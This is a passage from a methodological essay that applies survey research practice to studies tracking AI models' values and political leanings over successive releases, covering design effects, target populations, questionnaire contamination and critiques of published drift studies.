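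Releases from one developer have things in common. Parikh found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, while how it does so depends on the lab that built it. Generation is therefore something like a birth year and the lab something like a family, but neither fully determines a release's answers. It seems safest to treat each release as a new respondent and measure how closely it resembles other releases from the same lab.

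### Questioning one model during its training

Researchers come closest to a true panel when they question a single model at several points in its training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They saved copies of the weights (*checkpoints*) every 100 or 500 training steps. Each checkpoint answered the same 550 questions five times, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. A checkpoint inherits its weights from the one before, much as a person in a panel carries memory and habits from one interview to the next, so the researchers could see when a stance changed.

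Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. When Llama's 3-billion-parameter model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the share of its answers on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9 percent of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral. These differences match the training data, in which about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The people who compiled the two datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

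In the next stage, preference optimization, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that with standard data this stage changes values little, because the two answers in a pair usually express the same stance and differ in style. That conclusion fits their results on abortion better than those on climate change, where support rose by 20 points with one common algorithm and 27 with another, more than Alpaca had added on immigration. When the researchers built pairs that clearly disagreed about a topic, the effect depended on the algorithm. Support on immigration rose by 53 points with one and not at all with another.

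To get usable answers from the original models, the team added the word "Response:" to the end of each question, and apparently left it out for later checkpoints. The question wording therefore changed at the point where the largest shifts appeared, a weakness survey researchers would recognise. This can't explain why two datasets shifted the same model in different directions, but it could affect the size of both shifts. Asking an early checkpoint the questions in both forms would show whether it did.

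Outsiders normally see only the last checkpoint of a commercial model, so they can't attribute a difference between two releases to a particular stage of training. But the experiment shows that a routine choice of fine-tuning data can quickly move a stance by tens of points.

### Which models count

The *target population* of a survey is the group it is supposed to describe. A series on AI models has at least three reasonable candidates:

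- every release, counted equally
- the flagship, meaning the developer's most capable model at each date
- all models in service, weighted by how much people use them

The choice can decide whether there is a trend. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Anthropic's two budget models cooperated about 40 percent of the time, and its four larger ones about 70 percent. Suppose a developer has one budget model and one large model like these in the first year, and the large one handles 80 percent of requests. In the second year, the developer replaces them with two budget models and one large one, each of which behaves exactly like its predecessor of the same size, and the large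 one now handles 20 percent of requests.

| Cooperation rate | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release counted equally | 55% | 50% | −5 |
| Flagship only | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Weighted by use | 64% | 46% | −18 |

All three rows are correct. The figure in the last row describes what users encounter, and it falls by 18 points even though neither type of model has changed.

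A similar problem affects one of Affonso's main results, that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over successive generations. The first figure is for GPT-4o mini and the last is for GPT-5 nano, a smaller class of model. Among the minis alone, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 percent, and between the two nanos it fell from 15.1 to 1.5 percent. The decline in small models is real, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o mini, so someone who used only OpenAI's larger models might never have noticed a change.

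*The One-Word Census* (2026) found opposite trends depending on which models were included. It asked 105 models to name one example of a category, such as a language or a dance, and measured how unusual each answer was. Across 58 models from six large providers, later releases tended to give more conventional answers (rank correlation −0.27). Among Claude's flagships, later releases tended to give more unusual answers (+0.40), because the newest generation had moved away from the consensus.

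Researchers who want to know what the public is exposed to should weight each model by how much it is used, though they will often have to estimate the weights. Tracking a flagship series suits questions about how values change as models become more capable. Counting every release equally is the easiest method, but its results are the hardest to interpret because a developer can shift the average by publishing several small models. Researchers should choose the population before they see the results, since choosing it afterwards would often let them select the trend they report.

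### Many answers from one respondent

A researcher can collect 3,000 answers from one release in an afternoon, but they are still the answers of one respondent. Repeated answers to one question also resemble each other, so the design effect applies to them as it does to paraphrases. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between them,

effective number of answers = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

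For 30 questions asked 100 times each, with ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, so the 3,000 answers are worth about 59 independent ones. Further repeats add almost nothing:

| Answers to each of 30 questions | Total answers | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 60 |

The limit is 30/ρ, or 60. A hundred different questions asked once each would give a better estimate than 30 questions asked a thousand times.

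A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten judgments were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones. Those were classification tasks, and correlations may differ for questions about values. They can also differ between releases. In *The One-Word Census*, DeepSeek's V3-0324 gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. The same number of repeats therefore provides different amounts of information about the two models.

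*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared flattery and excessive agreement in three generations of Gemini models. Eight model versions answered the same 350 prompts under three sets of instructions, producing 8,830 responses. The paper reports that responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set carried about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, and the published margins of error were about 2.3 times too narrow.

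The differences between generations remained when the researchers compared them prompt by prompt. That comparison is more precise than you would expect from the figure of 1,716. When two releases answer the same questions, subtracting their scores removes the effect of a question that draws high scores from both. The precision then depends on how much the *shift* varies from one question to another. Researchers can average the repeats for each question, subtract one release's averages from the other's, and calculate the standard error from those differences. This requires the answers to each question, but *The Moving Target* kept only the totals for each set of 200 items.

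### From one release to the next

Each source of variation answers a different question, and researchers have to use the one that matches their claim.

| What varies | What it can tell researchers |
|---|---|
| Repeated answers to one question | How consistently this release answers that question |
| Questions on one subject | Whether other questions would give a similar result for this release |
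| Releases from one developer | How far the developer's next release may differ |
| Developers | Whether a pattern holds for AI models in general |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example in which the first two are easy to confuse. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts led Claude 2 to give a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are a fair sample, the true share of such prompts is between 0.3 and 3.1 percent. But users receive responses, and for one of the four prompts the model gave a harmful one in only about half of its attempts. The published figures don't show what share of all responses were harmful.

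Extra precision in the upper rows of the table doesn't help with the lower ones. Suppose a developer's releases vary around a stable average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and researchers have measured four of them with a standard error of 1 point each. Using the average of the four to predict the next release gives a standard error of √(10² + (10² + 1²)/4), or 11.2 points. Measuring all four perfectly would still leave it at 11.2. Because four releases give only a rough idea of how much releases vary, the 95 percent range extends about 36 points on either side of the prediction.

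Real series can be less stable than this. In Affonso's data, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 percent of the time, 2.5 Flash 28.5 percent and 3 Flash 56.8 percent. Nobody could have predicted the third model's rate by measuring the first model's more precisely.

Claims about models in general need many models for the same reason. Didenko and colleagues note that the usual corrections for clustering work well only with about 50 or more clusters. When each model is a cluster and a study has 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false positives 5 percent of the time gives them 8 to 12 percent of the time.

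### Respondents who have seen the questions before

Asking people questions can change their later answers, an effect survey researchers call *panel conditioning*. An interview may prompt people to think about a subject or look up an answer. They may also come to trust the interviewer more, or learn which replies lead to extra questions.

*Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Halpern-Manners, 2013) used the GSS panel to measure panel conditioning. In 2008, some respondents were in their second interview, having started in 2006, while others were new. Comparing them directly would be misleading, because people who agree to a second interview differ from those who drop out. Halpern-Manners therefore kept only the new respondents who returned for a second interview in 2010. This left 1,536 experienced respondents and 1,581 new ones, all of whom answered the same questions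 in 2008 and completed a second interview.

Of 297 items, 35 differed between the groups at the 5 percent level, compared with the roughly 15 expected by chance. Ten differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, including those in the first two rows below.

| Answer in 2008 | Second interview | First interview |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2% | 7.9% |
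| Public assistance for Black Americans is about right | 53.5% | 43.6% |
| People have a right to make hateful speeches in public | 67.1% | 60.8% |
| Sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 34.9% | 30.8% |
| Correct answer about the source of radioactivity | 84.8% | 79.4% |

As a check, Halpern-Manners compared the groups on 19 items that neither had seen before. The groups differed on one item at the 5 percent level, as expected by chance, and on none after the correction. So the two groups were probably alike apart from their experience of the survey.

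The effects are large compared with real trends. A difference of four points, like the one on sex before marriage, is about as much as the average GSS attitude changes in twelve years. Conditioning may make some answers more candid, as people come to trust the survey, but it still makes a second interview hard to compare with the first.

The problem varies between panels. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Pew Research Center, 2021) found little evidence of such errors in Pew's own online panel. In one test, Pew asked randomly chosen members certain questions more often than it asked others around the 2020 election. The analysis covered six variables about politics and media use, far fewer than the GSS study. It also compared people with more and less exposure, so it could have missed an effect that the first interview had already produced in everyone.

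### Published questions in later training data

Questioning a release does not condition it in this way, because its weights are fixed and separate requests share no memory. Publishing the questionnaire could condition later releases, though, because its items, scoring key and past results may end up in their training data.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality, values and morality. When the researchers removed the key word from an item, the models supplied it 39 percent of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 40 percent and GPT-5 at 79. Models could also name the trait an item measured almost perfectly, and newer ones were good at choosing the answer that would produce a requested score. GPT-5 missed the requested score by 0.10 points on average, compared with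 0.77 for GPT-4o and at least 1.7 for random answers.

A model that had never seen a personality test could still produce some of these results, by working out that an item about being reserved concerns extraversion and which answer would give a high score. When the researchers asked for the text of items by number, the average reply was no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would have been. GPT-5's replies were noticeably closer, which together with the missing-word results is fair evidence that it had learned some of the items. Han and colleagues did not test whether knowing the items changes how a model answers when nobody asks it to aim for a score.

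Exposure to the questions could push a trend in either direction or have no effect. A model might repeat the typical human answer it has read, or the answers that papers report for earlier models. The effect may also grow with each release as more people quote the questions, which would make it harder to spot than a sudden break. The GSS can always interview people who have never taken part, but researchers can't get a current model that hasn't seen a famous questionnaire.

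### Held-back items and parallel forms

Researchers can keep some items unpublished, and use them as Halpern-Manners used the 19 new questions. If they write 60 items to one specification and choose 30 at random to publish, the two halves should show the same trend apart from chance and exposure. Then

estimated effect of exposure = change on published items − change on held-back items

If scores rise by nine points on the published items and four on the others, the best estimate is that exposure added five points. Choosing the published items at random is important because researchers who publish their clearest items and withhold the awkward ones would be comparing two different questionnaires.

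This check needs many items. If the shift between two releases varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 30 items is 15 × √(2/30), or 3.9 points. Researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting an exposure effect only if it were about 11 points or larger. More repeats would barely help because of the design effect, and detecting an effect half that size as reliably would take 120 items in each set.

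Held-back items also have to stay hidden. Testing a commercial model sends the items to the company that runs it, so researchers need to know whether the company may train on what it receives. Running a model on their own computers avoids this problem. But outsiders can't judge whether a hidden question is ambiguous or loaded. Researchers could let a few independent reviewers read the items, and could publish each set after its last use.

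*Parallel forms* are sets of different items written to measure the same thing, so that a new set can replace one that has become too well known. To connect the results from the old and new sets, researchers need a period when they use both, as with any new instrument. Models released before the old set was published are especially useful for this, because they can't have trained on it.

New wording removes only the effect of what a model has learned about particular items. A model trained on hundreds of questionnaires may still recognise the format of a new one, so researchers also need some questions drawn from real use.

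## Published claims that AI values have shifted, checked against survey practice

Several research groups have put the same questions to successive AI models and reported that the models' values shifted. Most of these studies are about politics, and they most often find a small shift to the right. Survey practice suggests checking five things in each study: whether the questions stayed the same, whether the result holds under more than one wording, whether the researchers knew which model version answered, how much an unchanged model's answers would have appeared to shift, and how many independent observations the margin of error is based on.

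The precedent is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mainly on task performance. It reported how often one version's answers disagreed with each other. Naser (2026) later traced moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan points out that neither the 2023 comparison nor the later studies of deployed models, including Naser's, state the smallest change they could detect. Without that figure, readers can't tell a small shift from noise, or a true absence of change from a test too weak to detect it.

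### ChatGPT's reported move to the right

Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *"Turning right"?*, gave several versions of ChatGPT an adapted form of the 62-statement Political Compass. They repeated the questions more than 3,000 times with each model, according to Desmarais (2025) at Euronews. Every version stayed on the libertarian left. But according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*, newer versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored further right than older ones on economic and social issues.

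The study kept good track of the model versions. ZME Science's *ChatGPT Seems to Be Shifting to the Right* gives them as 0613 and 1106, for 13 June and 6 November 2023. The shift "over time" therefore took place within five months, three years ago.

With thousands of runs, almost any difference is statistically significant. Suppose a model's economic score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of half a point, on an axis from −10 to 10. With 3,000 runs per version, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/3000), or 0.013 points, so a shift of 0.03 would be significant. Yet in the experiment by Levy Yeyati's team, rewording the English statements moved four of five models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. A significant result here rules out random variation between runs, but it doesn't show that the score would have shifted the same way with a different set of statements.

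Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* by putting their statements to dated versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with several different prompts. They also tested how much the results changed when instructions assigned the model a role. Across 4,000 answers, newer models leaned less to the left, though their personality profiles remained progressive.

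Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) found a different pattern across the same span of models. In *Same Model, Different Politics? Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, they gave the questionnaire to three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2) in English and Spanish. The models' economic scores in English were almost identical. They object that research on ideological drift typically assumes that the language of the questions makes no difference.

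The two teams may disagree because they used different prompts or different statements. They may also have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, which the 2025 study suggests can affect the results. Giving both questionnaires to the same dated versions would show which of these differences explains the disagreement. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that particular versions answered particular statements further to the right. It's too weak to establish that OpenAI's models in general have moved right since 2023.

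### Steps, slopes and hedging

*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. Each week the researchers asked 200 questions on 12 political topics, derived from real changes in regulation. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, more so for some topics and models. The shifts often coincided with new releases, and the models hedged more over time.

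If a model's answers change mostly at releases, the number of releases in a series matters more than the number of weeks. Suppose a 36-week series in which a model's score stays the same for 18 weeks, moves up three points when a new version replaces the old one, and stays the same for another 18. A straight line fitted to the weekly results rises by an eighth of a point a week, or 4.4 points in all, and accounts for three-quarters of the variation. This looks like a convincing trend and predicts further movement, but the series contains only one change, the difference between the old version and the new one, which are in effect two separate respondents.

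The growth in hedging can also make a left-leaning model appear to have moved right. On a scale where left-leaning answers score −1, neutral answers 0 and right-leaning answers +1, a model that leans left in 30 percent of its answers and right in 10 percent averages −0.20. If a third of the answers on each side turn into hedges, which count as neutral, the shares fall to 20 and 6.7 percent and the average rises to −0.13. The model still leans left three times as often as right, and no answer has crossed from one side to the other.

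*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire about political principles, with their votes on bills from Swiss referendums. Models that sided with the left on principles moved towards the centre-right on the bills. The paper's main explanation is that left-wing parties more often recommend voting for change. A model that becomes more reluctant to approve anything will then agree less with the left, even if it rejects left-wing and right-wing proposals equally often, as Grok and Mistral did.

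A new release can also be more willing to take sides than its predecessor. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) repeated the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the first test question and to the first message pressing for an answer. Under further pressure, it took a position with 56 percent of strongly liberal users. Grok 4.3 took a position with 34 percent of them straight away. If researchers had scored only the answers that took a side, they would have compared very different selections from the two releases. Studies of political drift therefore need to publish two series: the share of answers that take a position and the political balance of those answers.

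### A month of daily measurements

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) shows how much apparent drift can come from noise. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to rate 40 actions by the last four US administrations and 15 hypothetical reforms, for a total of 16,500 judgments. The chatbots rated each action from −5 to +5 by its effect on the long-term flourishing of the American population. These ratings mix values with predictions about consequences.

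The second run each day immediately followed the first and used an identical prompt. The order of the items changed from day to day. The table gives the average size of the difference between two ratings of the same action.

| Ratings compared | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same configuration, same day | 0.27–0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same configuration, next day, new item order | 0.08–0.20 more |
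| Same configuration, 25 days apart instead of one | a further 0.06–0.14 (Mistral about 0.3) |
| Configurations from different providers, or Sonnet and Opus, same day | 0.67–0.88 |

A study with only one run at each end of the month would have found differences of about half a point and might have reported them as drift. Much of that gap was already present between two runs on the same day. For some configurations, most of the rest appeared overnight. Vasilyev attributes this overnight change to the new item order, because a day of news can hardly change a judgment of something a president did years earlier. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of item order from that of the date, since the order changed every time the date did. Using the same order on some pairs of days would have separated them.

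Most of Mistral's larger shift occurred on 27 September, when its chat interface switched to a new system. The average size of its ratings fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.05 to 2.92. The company had announced the migration, but the most visible sign in the interface was that "incognito mode" was now called "Temporary chat".

On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral ratings than usual to the actions of all four administrations. At its high effort setting, the share of zero ratings rose to 8 percent, from about 1 percent on other days. The ratings returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev continued to question Opus 5.

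This episode is relevant to the shifts that *Changing Tunes* found around new releases. A researcher who questioned Opus 5 weekly from 13 September would have missed all five unusual days. One who started on 15 September would have seen cautious ratings in the first week and firmer ones from 22 September. The second series would appear to show a change of judgment that coincided with a release, even though it contained no answers from the new model. Researchers using weekly results need a few extra runs on neighbouring days before attributing a shift to a particular event.

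Claude Sonnet 5 also behaved differently on six days. It gave August 2026 as its knowledge cutoff instead of January, wrote comments about 16 percent longer, and rated the reforms as less beneficial. Vasilyev tested this by comparing daily averages, which avoids counting hundreds of ratings from one day as independent evidence. The test still treats the days as interchangeable, although neighbouring days may resemble each other for other reasons. Better evidence comes from 22 September, in the middle of the episode, when Sonnet briefly returned to its old cutoff and usual style.

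Cen and colleagues (2025) provide a precedent for daily questioning in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, for which they queried twelve models almost every day. They found both gradual drift and sudden shifts, some of them unexplained, as Vasilyev notes. However, most of their published analysis pools responses across dates to answer other questions.

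### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

The claim in *Do LLMs Have Values?* covers a much longer period. The study put 150,000 queries, spread over 625 scenarios, to each of 106 models. It converted the answers into scores on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 people from wave seven of the WVS. Each model appears as a cloud of points because its answers vary. According to the study, these clouds become denser from GPT-2 in 2019 through GPT-4o to GPT-5, and across three generations each of Qwen and Llama.

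The study's own figures don't show a steady tightening.

| Model | Spread of its answers | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |

The spread grew by half from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. The even newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the largest spreads in the study's table, 0.453 and 0.480. The tightening may therefore be mainly a difference between GPT-2 and the later models.

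That contrast has a simpler explanation than values stabilizing. GPT-2 predates instruction tuning, so it often can't use a rating scale sensibly. If its answers are close to random, they will scatter widely whatever its values. This is a failure of measurement invariance. The study also found that instruction tuning made answers cluster more tightly even within a single generation of a model, which supports this explanation.

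The study's maps also need to be read with caution because they use a method called UMAP to show ten dimensions in two. UMAP keeps similar profiles close together but does not reliably preserve how spread out a group is. Numbers calculated in the original ten dimensions are better evidence of whether models converged, and for the GPT models listed, they suggest divergence.

The size of the study doesn't help with this, because the claim is about generations and the maps include only three from each family. The study does average 240 queries per scenario for each model, and its many scenarios protect against relying on one wording.

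An older study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), compared models' choices in moral dilemmas with people's and found no common direction of change. In three successive small Gemma models, the distance from human judgments rose from 1.1 to 1.2 to 2.0, while GPT-3.5 versions stayed between 0.7 and 0.9. These distances can't show which moral preferences changed, because two models can be equally far from the human average in opposite directions.

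### Eight points of change in four open model lines

*The Moving Target* comes closest to addressing how much change noise alone would produce. It scored three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five sets of 200 items, using three prompt templates. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.00 percentage points between neighbouring generations. The researchers calculated that the average would have been 2.22 points if nothing had changed.

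A rough calculation reproduces the second figure. Each score averages 3 × 200 = 600 answers. If about 55 percent are correct, its standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/600), or 2.0 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is 2.9 points. The average size of a bell-curve error is 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the average error in the difference is 2.3 points.

This treats all 600 answers as independent, although each item appears three times. If the three templates always drew the same response, a score would contain only 200 independent answers and the expected change would be about 4.0 points. Giving every generation the same items has the opposite effect, because it removes some noise from the comparison. The researchers acknowledge both effects, so they present the ratio of 3.6 only as a description, without a significance test. The average stayed between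 6.36 and 9.43 points when they left out individual benchmarks or model lines or changed the scoring, so the finding doesn't depend on one unusual case.

It is less clear that the eight points measure change over time. The second and third Yi "generations" are Yi-1.5-6B and Yi-1.5-9B, two sizes of one model released in the same month. Their scores differ by an average of 8.9 points, more than the overall average. Differences between releases can therefore be large even when the releases are less than a month apart.

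The scores also measure something other than values. The five benchmarks test whether models:

- choose true answers over common misconceptions (TruthfulQA)
- avoid relying on social stereotypes (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs)
- recognise toxic text (ToxiGen)
- tell harmless requests from harmful ones (XSTest)

A model's score on any of these tests can fall because of less knowledge or errors in handling the format, even if its preferences haven't changed. Four of the five tests also differ from their standard versions.

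Scoring may account for some of the largest changes. Qwen's TruthfulQA score rose from 42.5 to 51.3 percent, then fell to 24.7. One of the three templates asked for reasoning, but the software stopped every answer after 64 tokens and took the last option letter it found. If a newer model writes longer explanations, it may be cut off before its conclusion, and the software may record an option mentioned along the way. The researchers kept only totals, so nobody can check whether this happened. The audit still gives good reason to retest each release, but it provides little evidence about whether the models' values changed, and it covered only small open models with at most 12 billion parameters.

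### Exchange rates on newer models

In 2025 an update applied a method similar to that of *Utility Engineering* to newer models. The main result, as summarised in *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, was that Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. The others rated white people or men as much less valuable than other groups. The update's author believed that xAI had done this deliberately, since it matches Elon Musk's views.

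This comparison between models can't show a shift unless earlier releases were also tested on the same items. The most quoted results of the original study concerned nationality, while those of the update concern race and sex. To make the results comparable, researchers would have to run the new items on GPT-4o, or the old items on the newer models, with identical settings.

They would also need to know how much the method's results vary when the same model is tested again. The original study reported that GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life at about 20 American lives. The ratios in the informal replication imply about 12 American lives with the original wording, and about two when the wording stated the deaths. A newer model could therefore score 12 where GPT-4o had scored 20 without being any more egalitarian.

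The groups' names are part of the wording too. In the update, "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" received very different values, although the terms describe the same people. Grok 4 Fast may value the groups equally, or it may respond less than other models to a label's connotations. If it reasoned before answering and the others did not, that difference alone could bring its ratios closer to one. Testing each group under two or three names, with reasoning on and off, would help separate these explanations.

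### The studies side by side

"Unclear" in this table means that the study's published summary does not settle the point.

| | Same questions each time | Several wordings | Versions locked | Own noise measured | Independent observations counted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *“Turning right”?* | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes, between runs | For these 62 items only |
| Aksoy and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
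| *Changing Tunes* | Yes | Unclear | No, it followed updates | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Do LLMs Have Values?* | Yes | Yes, 625 scenarios | Partly | Unclear | Not for claims about generations |
| *The Moving Target* | Yes | Three templates | Yes | Calculated, not measured | Only approximately |
| Exchange-rate update | Similar method | Some groups | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Vasilyev | Yes | No, but order varied | No, it used chat interfaces | Yes, twice a day | Mostly, by day |

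Nearly all the studies keep their questions the same, which is the easiest standard to meet, but none clearly meets all five. A missing "yes" under locked versions isn't always a mistake, because studies of chat interfaces measure what users receive, and users can't lock a version either. Such studies can report that a service changed, but they need a dated version for comparison to say that a model's values changed.

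### What permanent monitoring would keep and cost

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Metaxa and Engler (2026) propose replacing occasional studies with permanent monitoring. Automated systems would question many models daily or weekly on a wide range of topics and store the answers. After an election, researchers can't find out how a chatbot would have answered a question beforehand unless someone asked it at the time. Metaxa helped to build AI Watchman, which already tracks refusals in this way.

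An archive of answers alone would miss the conditions that shaped them. Companies add filters and hidden instructions to their models, a phone may run a smaller model than a website does, and chatbots increasingly remember facts about each user. Anyone monitoring AI values would therefore have to cover several devices and languages, and record which product and account produced each answer.

Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. They name cost as the most immediate obstacle but give no figure. Willison (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. At those prices, asking one model 200 questions 20 times each would cost roughly $83, assuming 100 tokens per question and 500 per answer.

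| Programme | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One model, one language, one round | $83 |
| The same, weekly for a year | $4,300 |
| Ten models in five languages, weekly for a year | $216,000 |
| Ten models in five languages, daily for a year | $1.5 million |

These figures exclude staff, storage and judge models. If each model reasoned for 2,000 tokens before answering, the bill would be almost five times as high. Even so, the weekly programme would cost far less than a round of the GSS.

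The best number of repeats depends on the purpose. Twenty answers to one question leave a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in support for abortion rights but not a gentle decline. For an average over many subjects, adding new questions improves precision more than repeating old ones, because of the design effect. If repeated answers to a question have a correlation of 0.5, spreading 4,000 answers over 1,000 questions gives an effective sample size about four times as large as spreading them over 200.

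*The Moving Target* instead recommends a new audit whenever a developer changes the weights, size, chat template or training recipe. For a model line with six releases a year, this would cost about $500 at the prices above. This schedule would miss unannounced changes like those in Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. To catch those, researchers could ask 20 of the questions once a day, for about $150 per model a year. Those 20 questions would probably be enough to detect a change as large as Mistral's, and the researchers could then run the full questionnaire within hours.

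Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and foundations and universities to share the infrastructure. They also ask a future US administration to revive the NSF's social science directorate and fund such monitoring. Because some companies may threaten to sue, as social media companies have done, Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect researchers who audit models in the public interest.
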